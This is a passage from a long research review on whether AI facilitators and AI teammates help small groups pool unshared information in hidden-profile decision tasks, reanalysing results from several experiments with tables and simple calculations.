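An AI with the full record can recommend an option that hardly anyone preferred at the start. People who were about to count votes then have to explain why the AI disagrees, so they return to the facts. An AI with a partial record faces the same hidden profile as everyone else. In the invented review, an AI that replaced the security analyst would have three facts for operator error and one for misbehaviour. If it weighed them equally, it would recommend operator error, and the others might take this as independent confirmation.

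Zercher and colleagues also assume that AI members don't tend to withhold unshared facts and aren't affected by human discussion habits. Both AIs should therefore reduce shared-information bias, but the one with the full record should reduce it more than the one with only part of it, because it can supply every fact.

Social validation complicates this. When the AI has the full record, at least one person on the team also knows each fact it reports and can vouch for it. When the AI has a partial record, nobody can vouch for the facts that only it knows, and since language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, colleagues may take a true but unfamiliar fact for an error. The team is therefore more likely to doubt the AI with the partial record, even though it has no other source for those facts. It could manage without the AI with the full record if its members told each other everything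 they knew. Zercher and colleagues committed in advance to predictions about bias and negotiation, but treated trust and decision accuracy as open questions.

### Using the facts is the harder step

Alsobay and colleagues distinguish between making information available and using it. A facilitator that asks everyone to contribute makes more facts available, but group members still interpret those facts in light of their earlier impressions. A group that hears most of the facts may therefore remain far from the position of a group that had them all from the start.

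Faulmüller and colleagues add that people who check unwelcome facts more closely are not necessarily acting in bad faith, since a clash with a belief is a fair sign that something may be wrong. They also cite Jonas, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and Thelen (2001), who found that the bias towards welcome facts is stronger when information arrives piece by piece than when it arrives all at once. This is a problem for facilitation, because drawing out facts one at a time presents them in the way that makes them easiest to discount.

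Dennis (1996), in *Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making*, made this argument about software that lets group members type their contributions. He wrote in his subtitle that you can lead a group to information but can't make it think, and he considered several reasons why. People may have been unable to fit new facts into what they already knew, or the way they used the software may have interfered. Typed facts may also have been less noticeable than spoken ones, or seemed less credible because they were anonymous and feedback came late. An AI facilitator might make a fact more noticeable and credible by repeating it promptly and naming the colleague who supplied it, but this would help less if someone couldn't see how the fact bears on the choice.

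Alsobay and colleagues criticise facilitation that only collects and organises facts, including their own version, but they don't conclude that AI can't improve decisions. They suggest alternating between collecting facts and reflecting on them, or having members rank the options in stages. They also mention the Delphi method, in which people give their judgments separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. An AI could also point out the trade-offs that matter most, though they warn that this risks bias and over-reliance. Hilmer and Dennis (2000), in *Stimulating Thinking*, tried a related idea, using software that made group members sort facts into categories so that they would have to think about each one.

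### Where the views fit together

| View | Facts mentioned | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can manage the discussion | More unshared facts, less repetition | Better, even if the AI has no facts |
| AI agents stay silent and people defer | The AI's own facts often stay unsaid | Worse when people know something important that the AI doesn't |
| The effect depends on what the AI knows | More with either kind of record, most with the full one | Best with the full record, uncertain with a partial one |
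| Using the facts is the harder step | More | Little change unless something also alters how people weigh the facts |

Much of the disagreement about facilitators is about how large their effect is. Let *S* be the chance that enough unshared facts come up, and *U* the chance that the group then chooses correctly. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the group succeeds with probability *S* × *U*. Suppose a facilitator raises *S* from 40% to 80%. If *U* is 90%, success rises from 36% to 72%. If *U* is 16%, the earlier estimate for groups that discount and then vote, success rises from about 6% to 13%. The success rate doubles in both cases, but an experiment with 70 groups in each condition, about the number Alsobay and colleagues had, would usually miss the smaller gain. Córdova and colleagues and Alsobay and colleagues could therefore both be right, but about different tasks.

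*U* may depend on whether anyone already favours the right option. Dennis, Hilmer and Taylor (1997), in *Information Exchange and Use in GSS and Verbal Group Decision Making*, suggest that extra facts can help a minority overcome the group's inertia. When everyone starts out favouring the same wrong option, no one argues for the new facts. Alsobay and colleagues gave their groups this harder starting point, while members of Córdova's groups started with facts that favoured different candidates.

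Zercher and colleagues worry that people will trust an AI too little, while Chen and colleagues worry that they will trust it too much. Both could happen in one meeting. The investigators might accept an AI's well-argued verdict and still dismiss the extra password, which only the AI can vouch for. Deferring to an AI does little harm if its record is complete, but a team outside the laboratory can seldom be sure that it is.

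The contradiction between Zercher and colleagues and Li and colleagues is harder to resolve. Zercher and colleagues assume that AI members don't withhold unshared facts, while Li and colleagues argue that AI agents fail to bring them up. Part of the explanation may be that an AI will readily list its facts when asked but won't recognise unprompted that nobody else has them. If so, a mixed team has a particular weakness, because the AI could use what the people know but doesn't volunteer what it knows, and the people discount what they hear.

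### The questions that divide them

- Does a facilitator without any facts improve the decision? Córdova and colleagues expect it to, while Alsobay and colleagues expect it mainly to increase the number of facts mentioned. An experiment has to measure both to tell these apart.
- Does it matter what the AI itself knows? For Zercher and colleagues this largely determines whether the team benefits. If good facilitation is enough, it should matter much less.
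- Do AI agents volunteer what only they know? The benefit of an AI with a partial record depends on this, unless its colleagues know to ask.
- Do people keep using their own knowledge after an AI has answered? If they don't, an AI with an incomplete record could cost the team facts that it would otherwise have used.
- Would a plain procedure do as well? A chair can ask each person for one new fact, and a form can make people rank the options separately. Córdova and colleagues think that fitting each intervention to the conversation is an important advantage of a language model, so their case for using one weakens if a fixed routine works equally well.

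## Whether an AI facilitator that holds no facts improves the decision

In two randomised experiments, a language model facilitated hidden-profile discussions without being told how good any of the options were. Alsobay and colleagues found that the AI drew out more facts but did not help groups choose correctly, whereas Córdova and colleagues found that it raised the share of groups choosing correctly from about a third to more than half. These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the gain in the second experiment came from more groups voting unanimously. Unanimous votes were only slightly more likely to be right with an AI facilitator than without one.

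### Choosing a host city

Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups, each with five decision-makers. The groups had ten minutes to pick a host for a sporting event from three fictional cities, Eldoron, Myloria and Cragnio. The full list had ten facts about each city, such as its friendly residents or its humidity, and each person's sheet showed 14 or 15 of the 30. If a favourable fact adds a point and an unfavourable one takes a point away, Eldoron scores 6 on the full list, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. On every person's sheet, however, Myloria scores 3 and neither of the others scores more than 2, so everyone had reason to start out preferring the same wrong city. The sheets stayed on screen during the discussion, so forgetting can't explain much of what went wrong.

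Some groups had no help. Others saw a single message at the start saying that people might have different information and that they should encourage everyone to share it. In the two facilitated conditions, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o ran the discussion. Both had the same main instructions, to draw out everyone's facts and keep track of pros and cons. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, not trained professionals. GPT-4o posted about every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

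| Condition | Groups | Extra facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | Every member added a new fact | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by counting the facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 70 | – | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| One-time message | 71 | 1.3 | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 70 | 0.4 | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 70 | 2.9 | 61% | 23% | 63% |

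The 2.9 extra facts that groups mentioned with the AI are about a tenth of all the facts in the task. These groups also mentioned more facts than groups with the message or a human facilitator, whose gains were small enough to be due to chance. Members of the AI's groups did not send more messages, so they mentioned more facts per message.

The differences in the final choice could be due to chance. With 70 groups in each condition, groups with the AI probably do between 23 percentage points worse and 6 points better than groups with no facilitator, so any benefit is probably small.

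The researchers scored the facts each group mentioned and worked out which city would have come first. The results, in the right-hand column of the table, help to separate whether groups mentioned facts from whether they used them. A simple count would have picked Eldoron in 63% of the AI's groups and 60% of the groups without help, so even groups that counted perfectly would hardly have gained from the facilitator, despite the extra facts it brought out. A likely reason is that asking everyone for everything brings out facts on all sides, including neutral ones, and the AI had no way to identify which missing facts mattered.

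The larger loss came afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the AI's groups had said enough to favour Eldoron, but fewer than a quarter chose it.

That shortfall depends on the researchers' scoring rule, which gave every fact equal weight. Nobody told the participants this, and they earned the same $3.75 whatever they chose. Before the experiment, 119 other people rated the facts and mostly agreed with the researchers about which were good and which were bad, but a group could still reasonably decide that weather matters more than tourism. The experiment also had no full-information condition, so it isn't clear how often groups would have chosen Eldoron if every member had all 30 facts.

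Alsobay and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to see how much weight the facts about each city had. Cragnio's score made almost no difference to the choice between the other two. Leaving it out, the logarithm of the odds of choosing Eldoron over Myloria was

0.395 × (Eldoron's score) − 0.734 × (Myloria's score).

Each point for Eldoron, the right city, multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.5, while each point for Myloria, the favoured wrong one, roughly halved them. A point for Myloria therefore counted for 86% more than a point for Eldoron. If the facts a group mentions give Myloria 3 points, as each member's own sheet does, Eldoron leads in a simple count once it has 4. In the model, it needs about 5.6 just to draw level, which is nearly the 6 it scores on the full list.

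One would expect this if people discounted facts that went against their first preference. But the model isn't proof that they did, because people who already preferred Myloria may also have mentioned more of its good points. That would produce a similar pattern even if everyone weighed all the facts alike.

### Choosing a professor

Córdova and colleagues had 138 groups of three choose among three candidates for a faculty post. Each candidate had a rating of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as publications, teaching and funding. All three members saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member also saw ratings for two that the others didn't. The best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each, but only one of A's four was among the ratings that all three members saw.

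One member's sheet favoured candidate A, another's favoured B and the third's favoured C. Everyone knew the scoring rule and had to answer a question about it correctly before starting. They could look at their sheets while they talked, and they earned a bonus if all three voted for the best candidate.

A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, an AI posted in the group chat. In the rest, each member had an AI that messaged them privately. Both versions used GPT-5 and the same procedure for deciding whether to send a message. Every ten seconds, the system checked for new messages from participants. When it found one, the model read the conversation and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 on how much each would help at that moment.

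- A summary scored higher when people were discussing several attributes at once, repeating themselves or asking what they had covered.
- A nudge scored higher when someone had not spoken for the last eight to ten messages, or had given only general impressions without naming an attribute.
- A devil's-advocate message scored higher when members agreed quickly and nobody objected.

Each score dropped if the AI had recently done the same thing. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message of fewer than 75 words; otherwise it sent nothing. If a participant posted while the AI was preparing its message, the system discarded the draft and started over with the updated conversation.

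This facilitator was better equipped than a newcomer to a meeting would be, because its instructions listed which attributes each member had on their sheet, though not the ratings. The public AI could therefore work out whom to ask about a candidate's collaborations, while each private AI knew only which attributes its own user had. In the invented incident review, this would be like telling the AI that the customer manager has the agent's closing report, but not what is in it.

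The AI's summaries also listed how many exceptional, good and average ratings had come up for each candidate. The candidate with the most exceptional ratings was the right choice, so a summary was close to a running score. Nearly everyone with an AI saw at least one summary.

| | No facilitator | Private AI | Public AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared facts mentioned about the best candidate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
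| Repetition of shared facts, compared with no facilitator | – | 52% less | 38% less |
| Messages agreeing on a choice, compared with no facilitator | – | 57% more | 59% more |
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

The rise in unshared facts with the private AI could easily be due to chance. The fall in repetition with the public AI could also be due to chance, though less easily. The conditions did not clearly differ in repetition until the analysis adjusted for how many messages a group sent and how many different attributes it discussed. The changes in what people said are therefore modest compared with the rise in correct unanimous votes.

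### How much of the gain is agreement

A group in this experiment succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate. If two voted for the best candidate and one didn't, the group failed, just as it would have if all three had agreed on the wrong one. An AI that persuaded the dissenter to join the other two would therefore raise the success rate even if it never changed the majority's choice.

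Córdova and colleagues report that the odds of unanimity were 4.11 times as high with the private AI as with no facilitator, and 4.75 times as high with the public one, but they don't list the number of unanimous votes. With 46 groups in each condition, those ratios fit 23 unanimous groups without a facilitator (odds of 23 to 23), 37 with the private AI (37 to 9) and 38 with the public AI (38 to 8). Subtracting the correct votes gives the rest of this table.

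| Vote | No facilitator | Private AI | Public AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous votes that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Across the two AI conditions, about 82% of groups voted unanimously, compared with 50% of groups without a facilitator. If unanimous votes had been correct 65% of the time, as they were without a facilitator, success would have risen to 0.82 × 0.65, or about 53%. More frequent agreement therefore accounts for about 21 of the 24 percentage points gained, and better accuracy among the groups that agreed accounts for about 3. More groups also agreed on a wrong candidate, 25% with an AI compared with 17% without one, although this difference is small enough that it could be chance.

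The extra agreement still has some value. The accuracy of unanimous votes held steady, even though the groups that would have split without help were presumably the harder cases. With each version of the AI, 14 or 15 more groups were unanimous than with no facilitator, and 11 more were both unanimous and right. This suggests the AI helped groups settle their disagreements sensibly rather than just hurrying them into agreeing on anyone.

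The individual votes are unpublished, so the facilitator's effect on majority choices is unknown. Without a facilitator, A, the best candidate, might have had a majority in all 23 split groups or in none of them, so A would have won under majority rule in between 33% and 83% of groups. With an AI facilitator, the range is 57% to 75%. An oversight team that decides by majority can't tell from these numbers whether the facilitator would have improved its verdicts.

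The supplement shows more clearly how the groups used their facts. For each member, the researchers combined the facts on that member's sheet with those mentioned in the chat, then checked whether A had the most exceptional ratings.

| Members who could tell that A was best | No facilitator | Private AI | Public AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 groups right (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
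| Two or three | 9 of 18 groups right (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

The public AI put only slightly more members in a position to identify A, and the private AI didn't increase the number at all. If the public AI's groups had been only as good at turning knowledge into a correct unanimous vote as the groups without a facilitator, about 16 of them would have succeeded, rather than 26. Nearly all the improvement therefore came after members had shared the facts, when they had to use them and agree. The numbers in each cell are small, but this is close to the reverse of the city experiment, where the AI most clearly affected what people said.

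### Why the two results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments' results. The AI probably raised correct unanimous votes by 7 to 41 points in the hiring experiment, but at best by about 6 in the city experiment. The experiments differed in too many ways to identify a single cause from the numbers alone.

| | City experiment | Hiring experiment |
|---|---|---|
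| Members' own facts | All favoured the same wrong city | Each favoured a different candidate, one of them the best |
| Scoring rule | Participants did not know it | Participants knew it |
| Pay | Flat | Bonus for a correct unanimous vote |
| AI's messages | About every 90 seconds | When the AI judged that one would help |
| What the AI knew about members | Names and what they had said | Also which attributes they had information about |
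| How members answered | Each reported what the group had decided | Each cast a vote |
| What counted as success | A majority reported the best city | All three voted for the best candidate |

The bottom two rows probably matter most. In the city experiment, someone who still preferred Myloria could truthfully report that the group had chosen Eldoron. The reports matched in 254 of the 281 groups, so an AI had little room to raise agreement. In the hiring experiment, half the groups without a facilitator split, so a facilitator had plenty of room to raise it.

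In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided a real donation budget among charities. In the larger study, 225 groups each held three short discussions, one without a facilitator and two with different AI facilitators. Consensus was not significantly higher with an AI facilitator. But most groups were already close to full agreement by the end of their first discussion, so this experiment too left little room for improvement.

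Starting preferences are the next most plausible cause. In every hiring group, one person's facts already favoured the right candidate, and the other two had no common favourite. That person could persuade the others without the group pooling all its facts. This fits the finding that AI-assisted groups often succeeded when at most one member could tell that A was best. Nobody in the city experiment started with facts that favoured Eldoron, so more agreement would have meant more agreement on Myloria. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that the task would be harder if all members began with the same wrong preference.

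The scoring rule can't fully explain the result, because the hiring groups without a facilitator knew it too, and only a third of them succeeded. It may have mattered in combination with the AI's summaries. When everyone has accepted that the most exceptional ratings win, a summary that shows A ahead by four to three is hard to dispute, whereas with a list of pros and cons for three cities, each person can decide that the inconvenient ones are minor. Lightle and colleagues' students knew what each rating was worth in dollars, which also made inconvenient ratings hard to discount.

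Neither experiment varied the better timing or the devil's-advocate messages separately, so it is unclear whether either one helped. A more recent comparison gives some reason to doubt that timing alone changes decisions. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had an AI analyze 432 conversations led by AI facilitators with expert-written instructions. The AI wrote its own rules for when to step in and what to say, then revised them over several rounds. In 462 new conversations, the resulting facilitator sent about 25% fewer messages than the earlier ones, and participants reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking. The groups' results were about the same. The tasks were open discussions, negotiations over money and choices of a charity, not hidden profiles, and every group had an AI. Participants in the two sets of conversations were also recruited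 in separate rounds. The comparison suggests that a facilitator can talk less without doing harm, but not that better timing improves decisions.

The AI's knowledge of who had which attributes may have helped the public version bring out more unshared facts. That knowledge probably wasn't essential to the final result, since the private version lacked most of it and did just as well. Using GPT-5, which is newer and more capable than GPT-4o, might also have mattered, but no group in either experiment did the same task with both models.

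The invented incident review looks more like the city task. All four investigators initially lean towards operator error, and they have no rule for weighing skipped checks against an extra password. A facilitator without facts would probably get more of their evidence into the minutes without changing the verdict. A direct test would assign the same facilitator to groups whose members share a wrong preference and to groups whose members disagree, with and without a scoring rule, and would include publishing every member's vote.

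### Nudging people who say little

In the city experiment, the AI's main advantage over the human facilitators was that it kept calling on people. It addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, and at least once in every group. With the AI, the least active member of a group contributed more new facts than in groups without a facilitator, while the most active member contributed no more. Among groups in which everyone contributed something, the least active members did about equally well in all four conditions. The AI's benefit therefore seems to have come from getting silent people to contribute something rather than getting more out of reluctant speakers.

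In the invented review, each investigator has one unshared fact, so it would be enough for each to mention one thing, provided that it is that fact and not another detail about the permissions. A specialist with ten unshared facts would need to mention more.

Being called on in front of the group can be unpleasant. Some of Alsobay and colleagues' participants said the AI had reminded them to share more, while others felt pressured, and one said it was "like it singled me out". *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of delivering such a nudge. Forty-two groups wrote a slogan for a bake sale while a chatbot looked for whoever had contributed least. A private message addressed to that person by name worked best and was the most popular. In another version, the chatbot privately asked a more talkative member to bring the quiet one in, which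 people found less embarrassing than a public request from the chatbot.

Córdova and colleagues' participants preferred the public AI, rating it higher on all eight survey questions, though one difference was small enough to be chance. The two findings are compatible because the facilitators mostly did different things. Do and colleagues tested reminders that someone had said too little, which few people want others to see. The AI in the hiring experiment gave nearly everyone summaries, which are more useful when the whole group can refer to them. Some people with a private AI complained that it was telling each member something different. A facilitator might therefore work best if it gave summaries in public and reminders in private, although neither experiment tested that combination.

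A nudge can also make a group work less well. Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Using Digital Nudges to Enhance Collective Intelligence in Online Collaboration*, tested four automated nudges meant to help temporary online groups work together. A summary by the Tepper School of Business, where one of the researchers works, describes the results.

| Nudge | Result |
|---|---|
| Discuss members' skills and how to use them | Groups worked together better |
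| Discuss whether and how to divide the work | No effect |
| Discuss assignments, find gaps, resolve conflicts and tick off finished work | Weaker strategy |
| See live feedback on how much effort each member is contributing | Less total effort |

Feedback on effort made people in these groups try less. This is the most relevant failure, because meeting software can easily display who has spoken and for how long to draw out quiet members. The nudge that worked was asking members what they were good at. In an incident review, members might learn this way that the test lead had run trials or that the security analyst had the access logs, before anyone had to judge whether a particular fact was worth mentioning. These groups were not doing hidden-profile tasks, so the benefit for pooling is a guess.

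Private feedback to people who talk too much may work better. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, built an AI agent that collected colleagues' comments after a meeting and passed them on anonymously before the next one. It also asked each recipient to set a goal, such as leaving more room for others, and to recall a time when they had fallen short of it. In a laboratory study of seven groups whose members already knew one another, speaking time became more balanced.

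At a small consulting firm, people using the same agent couldn't judge a comment without knowing who had made it, and they didn't want to upset the hierarchy in their teams. They ended up using the agent to reflect on their own behaviour instead of sending feedback to others. An oversight team with a senior chair could easily have the same problem.

Balanced speaking time is a poor measure of whether a team pools its information. A junior engineer can talk for a quarter of the meeting about facts that everyone knows, or share a decisive fact in one sentence. Participants' impressions are even less reliable. In Parisi and colleagues' experiment, many of those who preferred the AI facilitators said that the AI had made the discussion more inclusive, but messages were no more evenly distributed among participants than without an AI facilitator. A company that judged its facilitator by a satisfaction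 survey could easily conclude, wrongly, that quiet members were contributing more.

### What a facilitator adds without having any facts

An AI that knows nothing about the options can still push a group towards one of them. In Parisi and colleagues' larger study, one charity received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with one AI facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the other. Judging from the transcripts, the AIs seem to have done this partly by repeating participants' proposals. When an AI wrote out a split that one person had suggested, it became a definite option that the others might otherwise have ignored. The researchers had not planned this analysis. There was also no correct way to divide the money, so the shift can't be called an improvement or a mistake.

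In a hidden profile, the same effect could help or hurt the decision. If the security analyst mentions the extra password once and the AI includes it in three summaries, the fact becomes more prominent than it would otherwise be. But an AI that repeats whatever people say most often will mainly repeat the vague instruction and the skipped check, because people mention shared facts more often. The facilitator in the hiring experiment was less likely to do this because its summaries listed each attribute once under the relevant candidate, however many times people had mentioned it.

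Another approach is to use the AI before the meeting starts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 people in 391 small groups. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them towards an answer. Their groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than groups whose members had not reflected beforehand. They also did better than groups whose members had reflected without the AI, and the benefit was greatest where people disagreed.

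The index rates how people discuss an issue, not whether they reach the right answer. Reflection before a hidden-profile discussion could even make the decision worse. Faulmüller and colleagues found that participants made much worse choices when they had stated a preference based on one misleading list before seeing the rest. An investigator who spends ten minutes with a chatbot thinking through the case for operator error may arrive at the meeting better prepared to defend that explanation. Having the chatbot help people list what they know before they form a preference would reduce that risk.

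## Whether it matters how much the AI has been told

The facilitators in the studies by Alsobay and colleagues and by Córdova and colleagues had no facts of their own, so they could only work with what people chose to say. An AI with its own facts can add to the discussion, and in the experiment by Zercher and colleagues, the number of facts it had made a large difference. Teams chose correctly 68% of the time when the AI had every fact, 29% when it had some of them, and 28% when there was no AI. The 68% is less encouraging for a real oversight team, because someone would have to collect all the facts before giving them to the AI.

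### Choosing a pilot

The student teams acted as an airline's selection committee and had to pick one of four candidates for a job as a long-distance pilot. There were ten facts about each candidate. Gamma, the best, had seven good points and three bad ones, while Alpha, Beta and Delta each had four good and six bad.

Sixteen of the 40 facts were shared: all the good points of the three weaker candidates, all three of Gamma's bad points and one of Gamma's good ones. The other 24 were unshared, with eight on each sheet. Each sheet therefore listed three good and three bad points for Gamma, and four good and two bad for each rival. Before the discussion, 23% of the students preferred Gamma, about what guessing would produce.

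The students had ten minutes to memorise their sheets and then up to 30 minutes to talk face to face. The researchers told them that each person had some facts the others lacked and that one candidate was best. Each member earned an extra €3 if the team chose the best candidate.

| | No AI | AI with the full record | AI with a partial record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| People in each team | 3 | 3 | 2 |
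| Facts the AI had | – | All 40 | The 24 on the missing third person's sheet |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 7 (28%) | 19 (68%) | 8 (29%) |

The AI was a chatbot called Alex, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered questions the team typed into a laptop. Its instructions were to judge candidates by their balance of good and bad points and to weight every point equally. It recommended Gamma when it had the full record, but always recommended one of the other three candidates when it had only a partial record, consistent with the facts it was given. The teams knew that Alex had relevant information but not how much.

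With so few teams, an AI given the full record could have raised success by anywhere from about 15 to 65 percentage points. An AI given the partial record could have lowered it by as much as 24 points or raised it by as much as 25, so the nearly identical results of 28% and 29% don't show that such an AI has no effect.

### More facts, same bias

Zercher and colleagues measured shared-information bias by comparing two kinds of coverage. If a team mentions a proportion *s* of the shared facts and a proportion *u* of the unshared ones,

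bias = *s* / (*s* + *u*).

A team that covers shared facts and facts only some members hold equally well scores 50%, and a team that mentions only shared facts scores 100%. Teams without an AI score 57.6 / (57.6 + 39.0), or about 60%.

| | No AI | Full record | Partial record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared facts mentioned | 57.6% | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39.0% | 78.7% | 57.6% |
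| Bias | 60% | 51% | 60% |
| Gamma's lead over each rival in the facts mentioned | 1.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

Teams with the partial-record AI mentioned far more unshared facts than teams without an AI, but their bias was the same because they also mentioned more shared facts. The bias measure depends only on the ratio of shared to unshared facts mentioned. A team that covers 90% of the shared facts and 60% of the unshared ones scores 60%, the same as a team that covers 30% and 20%, although the first team is much better informed.

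Teams probably mentioned more of both kinds of fact because the person at the laptop tended to read the AI's information aloud, as video recordings showed. The AI's partial record contained all 16 shared facts and eight unshared ones. If the two people in such a team mentioned 39% of their own 16 unshared facts, the same rate as teams without an AI, they would mention about six. Reading out the AI's eight would bring the total to 14, which is about the actual average. So there is no sign that the AI drew out more of what the people themselves knew.

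Zercher and colleagues conclude that both AIs reduced the bias. For the AI with a partial record, that conclusion depends on a second measure, which tracks how often teams repeated facts. The published scores on this measure are 61% without an AI and 58% with the partial-record AI, but the published averages used to calculate them would give about 35% and 40%, so it is safer to rely on the measure based on mentions.

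The bottom row of the table is a calculation of whether the teams had said enough. Count each good point as plus one and each bad point as minus one. On the shared facts Gamma scores −2 and each rival +4; on the unshared facts Gamma scores +6 and each rival −6. If a team mentions facts evenly across the candidates, Gamma's lead over each rival is

(6*u* − 2*s*) − (4*s* − 6*u*) = 12*u* − 6*s*.

Gamma is ahead whenever *u* is more than half of *s*, that is, when the bias is below 67%. The average team was below that limit in all three conditions. Even without an AI, the average team mentioned enough to favour Gamma, but the lead was only 1.2 points, and the team would have had to notice it without a written tally. Individual teams varied, and some probably mentioned more of their favourite's good points. Still, much of the failure seems to have happened after teams had mentioned the facts.

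### Facts that only the AI has

Zercher and colleagues attribute the poor result with a partial record to distrust. People give less credit to facts that nobody else can confirm, and the researchers argue that they discount such facts even more when the source is an AI. In the recordings, people often seemed more surprised by an unshared fact from the AI than by one from a colleague. They discussed it at length, became suspicious of the AI's information in general, and went back to the candidates they had first preferred.

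Some of the evidence is consistent with this. Teams with the partial-record AI questioned its answers nearly twice per discussion, while teams with the full-record AI did so about once. The partial-record teams followed the AI's recommendation in nine of 22 cases, compared with 19 of 24 for the full-record teams. In the end, 24 of the 28 teams chose someone whom at least one member had preferred beforehand.

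The difference in trust was small, though. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the full-record AI at 3.47 and in the partial-record AI at 3.21, both above the midpoint. They filled in the questionnaire after the discussion, so arguing with the AI for half an hour may well have lowered some teams' ratings. Zercher and colleagues also report that teams with the partial-record AI had the most intense discussions, but they divided by the number of people, and the two AI conditions were equal when measured per team.

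A bigger difficulty is that the partial-record AI gave true facts but a wrong recommendation. Teams were right to reject the recommendation, but they then chose another wrong candidate, even though the AI's facts combined with their own pointed to Gamma. Zercher and colleagues varied how much information the AI had, which changed both whether people could confirm its facts and whether its advice was good. People may have doubted the facts because the recommendation seemed odd. The AI might have done better if it had listed its facts without recommending anyone, or if it had warned that its list was incomplete when it gave its recommendation.

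Distrust of the AI may not be needed to explain the result, since teams without an AI did just as badly. In both conditions, success depended on whether any member preferred the correct option, Gamma, at the start. All eight successful teams with the partial-record AI had such a member. The published test statistics are consistent with the numbers below.

| | No AI | Partial record |
|---|---|---|
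| Teams where someone preferred Gamma beforehand | 6 of 11 right | 8 of 11 right |
| Teams where nobody did | 1 of 14 right | 0 of 17 right |

With the full record, teams did about equally well with or without such a member. Ten of those 28 teams went against two members who had agreed on someone else. Only the AI with every fact regularly led people to an option that none of them had favoured. In the invented incident review, all four investigators lean towards operator error, so an AI that knew only about the extra password would probably not have changed the verdict.

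An AI can also supply facts that a colleague can confirm. In *It depends on the timing*, Yan and Gurkan (2023) had 47 teams of four meet by video call to rank five energy drinks by likely profit. The researchers posed as a chatbot and posted prewritten messages containing three decisive facts, starting either at the beginning of the discussion or halfway through. Each fact was also on one or two team members' sheets. Teams that received the facts early scored 8.2 out of 12 on average, compared with 6.5 for the others. People rated the value of the chatbot's information 4.1 out of 5 on average, so they can't have had much general distrust of it.

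Early teams scored 9.2 when two people had each of the chatbot's facts and 7.6 when one person did. This fits the idea that confirmation helps, but the gap could be chance, and the two groups also differed in how the rest of the information was spread. *Chatbot Catalysts* (Gurkan and Yan, 2023) likewise reports that early help led teams to exchange and combine more information than late help did. Every team in the energy-drink experiment had a chatbot at some point, so the experiment shows that early facts are better than late ones, but not how much the chatbot added.

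The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* (2026) concludes that people must be able to understand and verify what an AI contributes. Zercher and colleagues suggest checking the AI's information against original sources. Requiring a colleague to confirm it from memory would rule out the most useful contributions, which are facts the team didn't already have. In the invented review, the AI could cite the line in the system log where the agent created the extra password, so that anyone at the meeting could check it even though nobody there had known about it.

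### How much the full record already contains

The full-record AI's success is the strongest result in the experiment, but the researchers had already pooled the information. They wrote all 40 facts and gave them to the AI in one list, so it only had to read them out and count. Of the 22 teams that got the whole list from the AI, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the six teams that didn't get it. Teams decided what to ask, so careful teams may have been more likely both to request the list and to choose well. Still, the AI probably couldn't have helped much without the list.

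The AI was also the only member with notes. In a memory test before the discussion, the students recalled about two and a half of the six facts on their sheet about each candidate. In Lightle and colleagues' study, groups without an AI went from rarely finding the best candidate to always finding it once they could keep their sheets. Some of the 40-point gain probably came from having the facts in writing. Zercher and colleagues had no condition in which the team received the same 40 facts on paper, so nobody can tell how much the chatbot helped beyond supplying the list.

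In the partial-record condition, an AI replaced the third person, which made it a fair test of whether a team loses anything when an AI takes over a colleague's sheet. But this complicates the comparison with the full-record condition, where the AI joined three people. A team of two people is also less likely to include someone who happens to start out right. If each person has a 23% chance of preferring Gamma at the start, at least one member does so in 54% of teams of three and 40% of teams of two. The actual shares were closer, at 44% without an AI and 39% with the partial record, so this disadvantage can have had only a small effect.

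The researchers call their work exploratory. They preregistered the study, but turned some of its open questions into predictions about bias and negotiation only while revising the article. They inferred that distrust was the explanation from watching the recordings and reading the chat logs, and this still needs an experiment designed to test it.

The experiment also used an old model, a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 that responded only when people typed a question. A current model might detect that its teammates kept mentioning facts beyond the six it had about each candidate, and prompt them for more, which could make a partial record much more useful. The AI's own facts would be no easier to confirm, although people who have used better models may be more willing to believe them. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model.

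### Working out who knows what

An AI that starts with one person's facts and infers the rest from the conversation falls between an AI that has only one person's facts and an AI that has everyone's. Westby and Riedl built agents of this kind for their simulation of the art-theft teams. There were five suspects, and the teams differed in who could message whom. In some teams everyone could message everyone else, and in others messages had to pass along a chain.

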